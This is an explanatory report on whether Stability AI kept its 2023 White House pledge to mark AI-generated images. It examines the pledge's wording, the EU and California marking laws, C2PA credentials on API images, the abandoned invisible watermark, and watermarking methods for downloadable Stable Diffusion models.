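# Whether Stability AI kept its 2023 White House pledge to watermark AI images

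## What Stability AI promised in September 2023

Stability AI is a London company best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of generative AI models that turn written descriptions into pictures. The company and its research partners released the first version in 2022 and let anyone download it. Stability AI has since added audio, video and 3D models, and in August 2026 it raised $76 million from investors including Warner and Sony, according to Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing* (2026).

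People can use these models through Stability AI's hosted service or download them. On the hosted service, the company runs the model on its own computers, and customers reach it through a website or an API, which lets other software send a request and get a picture back. People can also download an open-weights model, one whose trained parameters the company has published, and run it on their own machines. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a May 2023 statement in the records of the US House of Representatives, Stability AI described open release as its general policy, so that developers could freely use, integrate or adapt its models. The difference matters for marking pictures because every picture made on the hosted service passes through the company's computers before the customer gets it, while the company never sees pictures made with a downloaded model.

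Software can mark a picture as AI-made by attaching provenance data to the file or by putting an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Provenance data records where the picture came from and how someone made it, much as a phone stores the date and camera model with a photo. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for digitally signed provenance data, known publicly as Content Credentials. The signature lets software detect tampering but doesn't stop anyone from removing the data altogether, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes. An invisible watermark consists of changes to the pixels that are too small for people to see but that the right software can read. It can survive a screenshot, which copies the pixels but not the attached data.

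### The text of the pledge

Stability AI made its promise on 12 September 2023, when the White House announced that eight companies had joined a set of voluntary commitments on AI. The others were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Seven developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a first version in July, and Apple became the 16th signatory in 2024.

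The eight White House commitments range from security testing to research on social risks. The fifth, the provenance pledge, is meant to help people tell whether audio or visual content comes from AI. In the full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised to develop and deploy mechanisms "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A company could therefore keep the pledge by attaching provenance data to its images without watermarking them. The announcement gave "a watermarking system" as its only example, which can give the impression that the companies had promised watermarks.

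It is less clear what "robust" requires, because the text neither defines the word nor lists the edits that a mark has to survive. On a strict reading, data that disappears in a screenshot is not robust, so Content Credentials alone would fall short. A looser reading seems better, because anyone can strip attached data from a file, whatever its format, and the pledge still treats provenance as sufficient by itself. But "robust" has to exclude something, and a label that was lost whenever a file was saved or sent in the ordinary way would probably not qualify.

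The body of the pledge adds three further duties. One is that the companies "will also develop tools or APIs" that can determine whether their own system created a given piece of content. Stability AI therefore has to be able to recognise only its own output, a much narrower task than detecting AI content in general. The sentence does not specify who can use the tool. A tool available only inside the company might satisfy that wording, but it would not serve the aim stated at the start of the pledge, which calls for mechanisms that "enable users to understand" what they are looking at.

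The mark "should include an identifier of the service or model" that produced the content. Either one is enough, so a label that names the hosted service but not the model version would meet the pledge. The mark does not have to identify the user.

The last of the four duties is to work with other companies and standards bodies towards a technical framework for distinguishing AI content from content made by people. It is the least demanding, because the companies need only do this work "as appropriate" and don't have to complete a framework. Joining a body such as C2PA and taking some part in its work would probably be enough.

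Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories in their 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found that the commitments were often vague about both their purpose and which steps would satisfy them.

### Which models and pictures it covers

The pledge applies to "publicly available systems within scope". A line at the top of the document limits any commitment that mentions particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company that signed. The pledge therefore excludes everything Stability AI had released by 12 September 2023, even if it is still widely used.

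The White House document does not name that most advanced model for any company. For Stability AI's image models, it was most likely SDXL 1.0, released about seven weeks earlier, in July 2023. If so, SDXL 1.0 and earlier versions of Stable Diffusion are exempt, and the pledge covers only more advanced models. The clearest example is Stable Diffusion 3, which the company previewed in February 2024. Sina's *stability.ai发布Stable Diffusion 3 早期预览版，图片质量大幅提升* (2026), a repost of a news item from the time of the preview, described large gains over earlier models in image quality, in handling several subjects at once and in rendering text. Its successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5, followed in October 2024 and is covered for the same reason.

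It is less clear whether the pledge covers other releases, because the document contains no measure of power. SDXL Turbo, released in November 2023, is a version of SDXL that Stability AI retrained to produce a picture in a single step. It is much faster than SDXL, but it is unclear whether speed makes a model "overall more powerful". Stable Video Diffusion, released the same month, was the company's first video model, so there was no earlier one to compare it with. The sensible approach is to compare models of the same kind, and to treat the Stable Diffusion 3 family as plainly covered and the rest as open to argument.

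The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for images. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read this as covering only the next generation of models. The provenance pledge itself has the same wording in both versions. Presumably the White House changed the scope because several September signatories had no model near the frontier and would have promised almost nothing under the July terms. The change made the pledge stricter for Stability AI. Under the July terms, it could have released a model better than SDXL without marking its images, as long as the model stayed behind the best rival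 of mid-2023. The September terms covered such a model because it improved on Stability AI's own.

The pledge also covers only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and it sets no deadline for developing one. "Watermarking system" here has to mean whichever marking system the company chose, since the pledge allows provenance data as an alternative. Read literally, the timing limit rewards delay, because the pledge would not cover models a company released while it was still developing its marking system. A company that never built one would still break the opening promise to "develop and deploy" such mechanisms. Stability AI could not rely much on this limit, because it said in its May 2023 statement that it was already "implementing content authenticity standards" for its hosted applications, and it cited the C2PA standard. That was four months before it signed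 the pledge and nine months before it previewed Stable Diffusion 3.

The pledge also excludes content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" and content that people will readily recognise as the product of the company's AI, such as the default voice of an assistant. For example, Stability AI's May 2023 statement includes a picture that Stable Diffusion made from the prompt "photograph of an astronaut riding a pink horse". It looks like a photograph, but nobody would mistake it for a record of a real event. The company could therefore leave it unmarked, but would have to mark a photographic picture of a flooded street in a real city.

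This exemption is odd when applied to paintings and drawings. The pledge doesn't cover an AI-generated watercolour of a harbour, because it is easy to tell from a real harbour, but a viewer may be unable to tell whether a person painted it. The pledge's opening words, about understanding whether content is AI-generated, seem to cover that case. So does one of the reasons Stability AI gave in May for marking content, which was to protect human artists from "unfair mimicry or passing off". The exemption removes most of that protection. This may make little practical difference on a hosted service, where marking every file is simpler than separating the realistic pictures from the rest. But an unmarked cartoon is not evidence that Stability AI broke its pledge.

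### Enforcement and expiry

The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments. It also set up no way to monitor whether companies kept them, which Wang and colleagues consider a key design flaw. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything, and those reports cover what new models can do, where they fall short and how the company tested them. Stability AI never had to tell anyone how it was carrying out the provenance pledge. A lack of public evidence that it kept a particular clause is therefore weaker proof of a breach than it would be under a law that required reporting.

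The companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The European Union and California now both require AI-generated content to be marked, but neither requirement was in operation for almost three years after the pledge.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026) pointed out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period ended this week. A provider that fails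 to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so being based in London does not exempt Stability AI. The EU has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but companies that don't sign it are still bound by the duty. Stability AI was not among the signatories that the European Commission listed on 18 November 2026, although its rival Black Forest Labs was.

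California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day, 2 August 2026. At first it bound only providers whose systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and extended the Act to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. It therefore no longer matters whether Stability AI's service ever had a million monthly users. Websites that offer model weights for download will have further duties from 1 January 2027.

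The California Act closely matches the provenance pledge in substance. The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a provider to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The disclosure must include the provider's name and the system's name and version, and it must work with widely recognised industry standards. The provider must also offer a free tool with which anyone can check whether its system made or altered a file. The Act covers each of the pledge's main subjects, usually more strictly. For example, the mark has to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", whereas the pledge uses only the word "robust". The Act also has no exemption for older or weaker models. If subject matter were the only test, California's law would pass and Article 50(2) would come close.

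The expiry clause does not specify whose regulations count. The context suggests US federal ones, although a company could argue from the wording alone that any binding law is enough. Stability AI made its promise to the US government, which called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said in the same announcement that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. President Biden signed that order in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The commitments were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. A law that protects people in California or the EU leaves most Americans without that protection. The clause also covers all eight commitments together, with no provision for ending them one at a time, and a law on marking AI content has no bearing on red-teaming or the security of model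 weights.

Neither law clearly ends the pledge. Even on the reading most favorable to Stability AI, the pledge would have lapsed no earlier than 2 August 2026, so it would have covered the whole Stable Diffusion 3 family, released in 2024, for close to two years. After that date, the company has legal duties on the same subject that are stricter in most respects than the pledge they might replace.

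## How images from Stability AI's own service are marked

Stability AI attaches signed Content Credentials to images made through its API. In November 2023 it also announced an invisible watermark for these images, but by mid-2024 it said it was still investigating one. These credentials are therefore the only mark an API image can be expected to carry, and they are easily lost.

### How an image gets its record

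When a customer requests an image through Stability AI's API, the model generates it on the company's computers. The company adds a C2PA record to the file, and the API then returns it as a PNG, JPEG or WebP, the three image formats listed in *StabilityAI REST API*. According to Stability AI's transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the record indicates that a generative AI tool made the image and gives the model's name and version number. The record contains more than the pledge's identifier clause requires.

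C2PA ties the record to this one picture with a hash, a short string that software computes from the contents of a file. Changing even one pixel changes the string. Stability AI signs the record, including the hash, with a secret digital key, and a certificate links that key to the company's name. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that outside authorities issue these certificates. The company stores the signed record inside the image file.

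Black Forest Labs, a rival image company, follows the same steps for its FLUX models. The company's *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* lists the model name, version and time of creation among the contents of its record, and says that the record omits the customer's prompt and account details. A company can therefore identify the model without identifying the user.

Anyone who receives the image of the flooded street can open the file in a free online Content Credentials viewer. The viewer recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record and checks the signature. It also checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on its trusted list. If somebody has repainted the water or changed the model name, a check fails.

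A valid result proves that the holder of Stability AI's key signed this record for this picture and that neither has changed since, but not that the record is true. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, point out that the C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made an image, so a record can be valid and still misleading. But Stability AI has no obvious reason to claim somebody's photograph as its own output, so a valid record from the company is strong evidence that its API made the picture.

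A missing C2PA record proves almost nothing about where an image came from. The image could be a photograph, the work of a company that doesn't use C2PA, the output of a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, or an API image that has lost its record. The World Privacy Forum notes that the absence of C2PA data can lower trust in content, which would be unfair to a photographer whose camera doesn't add this data.

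### When the marking began

Stability AI announced around 1 November 2023 that it had "integrated Content Credentials and invisible watermarking" for API images. The announcement came near the end of a post about new products. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, told VentureBeat that adding both marks was the responsible thing to do. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI, which covered watermarks among many other topics, on 30 October. The order may have affected the timing of the announcement, but the company had been talking about C2PA since May.

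It is less clear whether both marks were already working. VentureBeat reported in one place that Stability AI "will integrate" the watermark and in another that it "is now integrating" both. Later that month, however, Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, told senators in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that the company applied imperceptible watermarks and provenance metadata to images generated through its interfaces.

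Stability AI had signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections, and in May 2024 Senator Mark Warner asked the signatories what they had done about it. He published the replies on 7 August, as MeriTalk reported. According to a summary by the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, Stability AI said that API content carried Content Credentials, but that the company was still "investigating ways to implement imperceptible watermarks" through the API. When the Brennan Center asked again in December 2024, the company's answer covered Content Credentials but did not mention a watermark.

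Signed metadata was in use in 2024, and probably had been since November 2023. People who date its adoption to 2024 may therefore be a couple of months late, but the difference hardly matters for the pledge, because Stable Diffusion 3, the first image model the pledge clearly covers, only reached the API in April 2024.

All of this information comes from Stability AI itself. Thorn, a child-safety organisation that collects progress reports from AI companies, lists Stability AI's transparency report among them, but *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) states that Thorn did not confirm or audit the reports. The Brennan Center also relied on companies' self-reports. Still, any paying customer can check an API image's metadata in a viewer, so a false claim about it would be easy to expose. A claim about an invisible watermark is much harder for outsiders to check because they need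 the company's detector.

The transparency report also covers video and audio, but the only audio format it mentions is WAV. The API can also return MP3 files. The provenance pledge covers audio as well as images, so unmarked MP3s would be a gap, and the report does not rule this out.

### What happened to the invisible watermark

In its mid-2024 reply, Stability AI said it was investigating ways to implement an invisible watermark, but Brooks had told the Senate that the company already applied one. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed in between.

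The transparency report suggests a reason. Stability AI says in it that the company had "found challenges" with watermarks outside the C2PA standard, that these watermarks degraded its images, and that it was still exploring other methods. It doesn't identify the watermarks it tried or say how much they degraded the images. The company may have applied a watermark in late 2023, disliked the results and removed it, or it may have announced the watermark before it was fully working. The watermark may also have been lost in a change of software, since the company was building a new version of its API in March 2024 and said that older versions would receive no new features.

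The public record does not show which of these happened or which watermark was involved, though it may have been the one already built into the downloadable code for SDXL. Removal seems the most likely explanation that fits both Brooks's statement and the later complaint about quality. There is no good evidence that API images carried an invisible watermark from mid-2024 onwards.

Dropping the watermark would not have broken the pledge, which accepts provenance data alone. The complaint about quality is plausible, because a watermark has to alter the picture, and a stronger one is more likely to be visible. But Amazon was adding both invisible watermarks and C2PA data to images from its Titan model by default in September 2024, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). Stability AI's quality problems may therefore have been due more to the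 particular watermarks it tried than to watermarking in general.

### How the metadata gets lost

Copying the flooded-street file or emailing it as an attachment keeps the record intact because every byte stays the same. A screenshot does not include the record. Converting a PNG to a JPEG or resizing the picture creates a new file, and the software may drop the record or keep it with a hash that no longer matches. Nemecek and colleagues note that re-encoding breaks the match even when the picture looks exactly the same.

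Uploading an image often removes the data, because many websites compress pictures or strip metadata. Some platforms do read it. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, published in September 2024, LinkedIn described an icon it shows on images with C2PA data, and Meta said it was labelling images from other companies' generators when it detected shared industry signals. The flooded street might therefore get a label when it is first uploaded, but a screenshot of it posted elsewhere would not carry the data.

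The API metadata probably qualifies as "robust", but only narrowly, and only on the looser reading that doesn't require a mark to survive a screenshot. It resists tampering and survives ordinary copying and sending of the original file. Someone could reasonably disagree if they consider posting on social media the ordinary way to send a picture, which is how a fake picture of a flood would mostly spread.

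*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a 2026 Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, recommends that companies use both kinds of mark. Companies would put an identifier in an invisible watermark and keep a copy of the signed record in an online store. If the file loses its record, software can read the identifier from the pixels and retrieve the stored copy. The watermark doesn't need to hold much information, because the details are in the stored record. Black Forest Labs already offers this kind of recovery as an optional step.

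Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with SDXL, one of Stability AI's own models. They switched off its built-in watermark and added Pixel Seal, a newer one from Meta. They then made altered copies by compressing the images, cropping them by 10% or imitating a screenshot shared on social media. Their software checked the watermark and the C2PA record together and classified all 3,500 test images correctly, which required finding the watermark in every altered copy.

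The same study also found a problem with using two marks. An image can carry a valid record that describes only human editing while its watermark identifies it as AI-generated, and a viewer that checks just one of them will miss the contradiction. Nemecek and colleagues cite work in which researchers used generative AI to remove many kinds of invisible watermark while keeping the picture's quality high. A watermark on the flooded street image would therefore survive screenshots and routine compression, but not a skilled person determined to remove it.

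OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and, like Stability AI, relied on metadata alone to mark its images long afterward. It began adding C2PA data in 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the fragility of metadata as the reason. This history makes it harder to single out Stability AI for relying on metadata alone in 2024. The complaint about image quality is also less persuasive now that a much larger image service has accepted any loss of quality the watermark causes.

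### Whether a public viewer counts as a detection tool

The pledge also calls on the company to "develop" tools or APIs that can determine whether its own system made a piece of content. For an unaltered API image, a public Content Credentials viewer does this well. It shows that Stability AI signed the record and which model made the image. Stability AI didn't build the viewer, but it would be petty to fault the company for using a shared tool.

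Once the record is gone, the viewer gives the same empty result for the image of the flooded street as for a holiday photograph or a picture from a rival's model. The World Privacy Forum explains that C2PA can recognise only information that somebody deliberately inserted, and that it was not designed to find traces of AI in the picture itself.

By itself, a public viewer for C2PA data seems to satisfy the clause only in part. The clause covers "a particular piece of content", whether or not its metadata has survived, and the people who most need an answer will often have only a screenshot. Stability AI could fairly argue that the clause is there mainly for watermarks, which are useless without a detector, whereas anyone can read C2PA data with the viewer.

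Other companies have gone further. In May 2026, OpenAI released a preview of a public tool that checks images for both C2PA data and SynthID, and in July it gave developers access through an API. If the tool finds neither signal, it doesn't report that the image came from somewhere else. The Brennan Center's summary also mentions a detector from the voice company ElevenLabs for speech made with its own system. Attackers can use a public detector to test altered images until the watermark no longer registers, and Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before companies release one. That risk could justify limiting access to a detector, but a company would still need to have one.

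According to the Brennan Center, Stability AI told Senator Warner in mid-2024 that it was still investigating ways to detect content. The company's later transparency report describes filters for harmful prompts and uploads but no tool for recognising its own images. It may have an internal tool, which it did not have to disclose. On the public evidence, Stability AI can identify its images while their metadata survives, but there is no sign that it can do so once the metadata is lost.

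### Images sold through Amazon Bedrock

Customers can also use Stability AI's models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many companies. Bedrock sells access to several Stability AI products, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stable Image Ultra and a set of editing tools. Amazon runs these models in its own cloud, so Stability AI's statements about marking images from its own API don't automatically apply to images made through Bedrock.

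There is no public confirmation that Bedrock images carry the same credentials. AWS's product page, *Stability AI in Amazon Bedrock*, mentions neither Content Credentials nor watermarks. Its developer guide, *Stability AI Image Services*, describes a response that contains the images, the random seeds used to make them and a code showing whether a filter blocked the request. The images could still carry credentials, because a C2PA record would be inside the image file and wouldn't need a separate entry in the response.

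Amazon says much more about how it marks images from its own models. It advertises the marks on Titan images, and in January 2025 it told the Brennan Center that its newer Nova Canvas model had both a watermark and C2PA metadata. Bedrock's watermark checker worked only for Titan images when Amazon replied to Senator Warner in 2024. This contrast is weak evidence that images from Stability AI's models on Bedrock are unmarked. A cloud company can sign images from another developer's models, as Microsoft does when it attaches Content Credentials to every image that OpenAI's models generate on its Azure cloud, with a certificate that traces back to the Azure OpenAI service.

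The pledge plainly covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 and has no exception for models sold through a partner. Even if Amazon operates the system, Stability AI could ask Amazon to mark images as a condition of sale, which it can't do in the same way with everyone who downloads a model. Amazon also promised to mark AI-generated images when it signed the White House commitments.

A Bedrock customer could check for a C2PA record by generating an image, saving the file exactly as it was returned, and opening it in a Content Credentials viewer. The sample code in Amazon's developer guide opens each image and saves it again as a new PNG, which would normally discard any C2PA record.

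## Images made with downloaded models

Stability AI cannot itself mark a picture made with a downloaded model before the user gets it. The user's own computer loads the weights, generates the picture and saves the file, using software the user chooses for every step. Stability AI can include a marking step in the code it publishes, though users can remove it, or it can try to train a mark into the weights. It published code with a marking step for its early models, but there is no sign that it used either method for the downloadable image models that the pledge most clearly covers.

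### The watermark in the early code

The first Stable Diffusion weights came with a short program for running them. According to its README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the program added an invisible watermark "to help viewers identify the images as machine-generated". The program for Stable Diffusion 2 did the same, according to a copy of its README on code.cat.casa (2022). Qodo, a software-testing company, describes a script in Stability AI's repository that reads the watermark. The script checks for 136 bits, enough for 17 characters of text. The SDXL code used a 48-bit message, which a copy on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, gives in full. Every image carried the same message, so it could show that an image came from the SDXL code but not who made it.

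These programs relied on *invisible-watermark*, a free library on PyPI. Its default method, DWT-DCT, is named after the discrete wavelet transform and the discrete cosine transform, which both describe a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns instead of a grid of pixels. The software hides the message in the strength of some of those patterns.

If someone makes the picture of the flooded street with SDXL, the watermarking software first separates brightness from colour and works on one colour channel, which helps to preserve the picture's quality. It then applies the wavelet transform. A different library, *blind_watermark*, documented on Docs.rs, uses a simple version that replaces each two-by-two square of values with four new numbers. One is half the sum of the four values, and the other three record how the values differ from left to right, from top to bottom and diagonally.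 The half-sums form a coarse copy of the channel at half the width and height, and the differences form three layers of detail.

Next, the software cuts the coarse copy into small blocks and applies the cosine transform to each. This rewrites the block as a sum of wave patterns, each with a number, called a coefficient, that gives its strength. The first coefficient gives only the block's average, so the software skips it and stores one bit of the message in the largest of the others.

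To write the bit, the software moves that coefficient slightly. It divides the number line into steps whose size is the strength setting, which is 36 in the library's published test. It then moves the coefficient to a quarter of the way through its step to write a 0, or three quarters of the way to write a 1. For example, a coefficient of 80 falls in the step from 72 to 108, so it becomes 81 for a 0 or 99 for a 1. Finally, the software reverses both transforms to get back an ordinary picture.

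The decoder doesn't need the original picture. It repeats the two transforms, finds the largest coefficient in each block and checks which half of a step it falls in. If compression has moved the 99 to 95, the decoder still reads a 1, but a shift of more than 9 in either direction would turn it into a 0. The decoder can reduce such errors by combining repeated copies of each bit. With blocks of four by four values, a picture 1,024 pixels square has 16,384 blocks, enough to write a 48-bit message about 340 times.

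In the library's own test, the watermark survived JPEG compression, added noise and a change in brightness. It failed when the picture was cropped, halved in size or rotated by 30 degrees, all of which misalign the decoder's blocks with the ones that carried the message. According to the library's page, the decoder may also misread an unaltered picture. The watermark could therefore survive some conversions that remove C2PA data, but a website that shrinks uploaded pictures would probably destroy it. It also has no signature, and the SDXL message is public, so anyone could add it to a real photograph.

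The watermark's largest weakness is that whoever runs the code can leave out the watermarking step. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion as its example of how easily that happens. Some users had a reason to leave it out. In *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, a discussion on the Hugging Face page for a pre-release version of SDXL, they blamed the watermark for specks in their pictures. This gives some support to Stability AI's later complaint about image quality. One participant pointed out that only one program added the watermark, so people who ran SDXL in other software never had it.

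### How rarely the mark reached finished products

Most people who use an open-weights model do so through an app or website that somebody else has built on it. In an audit titled *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, also known as *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested how often such products mark their images.

The researchers picked 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies that run their own models, 15 were apps and websites that accessed or named another company's model, ten ran on Hugging Face, and 15 were sold under their own brand without naming the model behind them. The researchers made at least two pictures with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused the deepfake request, they asked for a fake photograph of the river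 Maas flooding Maastricht. They then read each product's documentation and any available code, and checked the pictures for metadata, C2PA records and the two invisible watermarks for which they had found public detectors, including the one from the early Stable Diffusion code.

The researchers found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 generators, or 38%. Eight of the ten companies with their own models used one, but only 11 of the other 40 products did. Twelve generators used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, and Google's Gemini used both. Providers had not disclosed six of the eight watermarks, which the researchers found with the detector for the Stable Diffusion library. Five of those six products marked only some of their pictures. The most likely explanation is that the developers had copied the published code and kept the watermark without thinking much about it.

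Many other products built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs had no detectable watermark. The researchers also found no detectable watermark in images they made on the Hugging Face demo pages for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL 1.0. The pledge doesn't cover these older models, so leaving their images unmarked did not break it. But the results are good evidence that images often go unmarked even when a model's published code includes a watermarking step.

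The 38% figure is less useful as an estimate for the whole market because the researchers chose prominent products and made only a few pictures with each. They could also have missed watermarks that have no public detector. Some generators had no download button, and saving their pictures another way may have removed the metadata.

On images from DreamStudio, Stability AI's image-making website, the researchers found an invisible watermark but no C2PA data. Stability AI has reported the reverse for its API, so its statements about the API may not hold for the website. DreamStudio may still have been running older code.

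### Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5

The code for the newer models doesn't add a watermark. The README in Stability AI's official repository, *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024), covers both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and has no mention of one. The main script, available in a November 2024 copy as Gitee's *sd3_infer.py* (2024), converts the prompt into numbers, runs the model, decodes the result into pixels and saves a PNG. The earlier programs added their watermark between decoding and saving, but this script does nothing between those steps. It doesn't load the watermarking library or write any provenance data to the file.

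The published code therefore watermarked images from models that the pledge exempts but not from the models it most clearly covers. Restoring the old watermark would have had a limited effect. Stability AI describes the newer code as a "tiny reference implementation" and sends people who want other ways of running the models to Comfy, a separate program. Still, a default watermark would have marked some images and taken almost no effort to add, as the company already had the code.

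Stability AI acknowledges in its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* that content provenance "has not been implemented during the content generation process" for its openly released models, and lists this among the areas that need further work. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 both became available for download during the year the report covers. The company's statement makes it very unlikely that the weights contain a hidden mark that outsiders have missed.

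The admission is most damaging to a different promise, which Stability AI made in April 2024 when it joined a child-safety initiative led by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on technology and society. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company committed to including content provenance "by default in any image or video that our models output", with no exception for downloaded models. It released the Stable Diffusion 3 weights about two months later and the 3.5 weights in October, both without provenance. Provenance was therefore not a default, and by the company's own account it had not kept this promise a year after making it. The principles set no deadline for this step, so Stability AI could say that it was still working towards it.

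### Whether a downloadable model is a "system"

The White House pledge is harder to apply because it covers content from a company's "publicly available systems". Stability AI could argue that weights are only one component of a system, because they can't make a picture until somebody adds software to run them and usually an interface for typing in prompts. Whoever assembles these parts is in the best position to add a mark.

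EU law makes a similar distinction. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the AI Act's marking duty applies to systems, and that a model counts as a system only once it has further components, such as a user interface. Stability AI has long described its work in these terms. *Stable Safety*, a page about the company's policies, calls its models "building blocks" and limits its content authenticity standards to its "hosted services". The company's May 2023 statement to Congress had done the same, so the White House had some reason to know what Stability AI meant by marking its content.

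The argument for applying the pledge to downloadable models starts from its purpose, which was to let people recognise AI-generated pictures. Many of these pictures are made with downloadable models. When Meta announced a watermark for open models in 2023, it cited an estimate that models in three open repositories had produced more than 11 billion images. Stability AI was best known for models that anyone could download, so a pledge that excluded them would have missed much of what made the company relevant to the problem.

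The wording of the pledge also gives the reply some support. The pledge sets its scope by comparing models, not systems, and it allows a mark to identify "the service or model" that made the content. The White House seems to have used "model" and "system" loosely, without the distinction that EU lawmakers drew the following year. Stability AI also released an official script along with the weights for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Anyone who follows the README can type a prompt into the script and get a finished picture, and it is hard to explain why the script and weights together aren't a publicly available system.

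In its child-safety promise, Stability AI committed to marking everything its models produce, which weakens any claim that doing so was never its responsibility. But that promise uses the word "models" where the White House pledge uses "systems", and the company could argue that the two words cover different things.

On balance, the broader reading of the pledge is better, at least for the weights and code that Stability AI released together. The narrower reading is more persuasive when another company has built its own product from the weights, because Stability AI controls neither the software nor the finished picture. Even on the broader reading, it would be unreasonable to expect a watermark that no user could remove. Fair expectations of the company depend on what was technically possible.

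### Marks built into the weights

A better option than a removable step in the code already existed when Stability AI signed the pledge. Fernandez and colleagues, mainly at Meta and the French research institute Inria, published Stable Signature in March 2023. The method trains the watermark into the model, so the images it generates are marked without any extra step.

Stable Diffusion makes a picture in two stages. The model first produces a compressed description of the picture, and a part called the decoder then turns this into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder. It first trains two small networks together, one that hides a message in a picture and another, the extractor, that reads the message after the picture is cropped or compressed. It then discards the first network and keeps the extractor.

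The second stage retrains the decoder to put a fixed 48-bit message in its pictures. The training penalises the decoder when the extractor reads a wrong bit and when the new picture looks different from the one the original decoder would have made. The decoder learns to make nearly the same pictures with the message inside. This took about a minute on a single graphics processor and fewer than 500 training images, whereas training Stable Diffusion cost around $600,000, according to the paper.

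The extractor reads 48 bits from a picture and counts how many match the message. An unmarked picture should match about 24 by chance. The chance of it matching 41 or more is about three in ten million, so a picture that does almost certainly came from the marked model. With a stricter threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a billion, the researchers detected 99% of unaltered pictures, 84% after cropping away nine tenths of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. They tested a model that Meta had trained itself, not Stable Diffusion. IMATAG, a company that sells watermarking, later adapted the method to the weights of Stability AI's SDXL Turbo.

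A mark in the weights is harder to lose by accident, but someone who has the weights can keep training them. People often fine-tune Stable Diffusion, training it further on their own pictures to get a particular style or subject, and this can damage the watermark even if they aren't trying to remove it. Later researchers have tried putting the mark elsewhere. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one method that trains the mark into the part of the model that produces the compressed description, rather than into the decoder.

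The clearest figures on fine-tuning come from text models. *OpenMarkX* (2025) presents a method for training a watermark into the weights of open language models. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text, its detector caught 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but only 37% after 1,500. The best competing methods caught 48% and 23%. Image models may behave differently, so these numbers don't show how long a mark in Stable Diffusion 3.5 would last, but they suggest that it can't be relied on to survive heavy retraining.

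That is a poor reason to have no mark at all. Many people download a model and run it as it is, and a watermark built into the weights would appear in their images whichever program they used. It would also appear in images from products whose developers never considered watermarking. One argument Rijsbosch and colleagues give for marking at the model stage is that app makers would have to remove a watermark deliberately, whereas now they have to add one. Stability AI may have tested such methods and disliked the results, but it has not published any tests.

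### What the EU code asks of open models

The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content suggested that developers of open-weights models encode this kind of mark in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. This was meant to make compliance easier for companies that build products on those models. The European Commission's summary of the final June 2026 code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes no separate measure for open-weights models, so it gives no evidence that the suggestion became a requirement.

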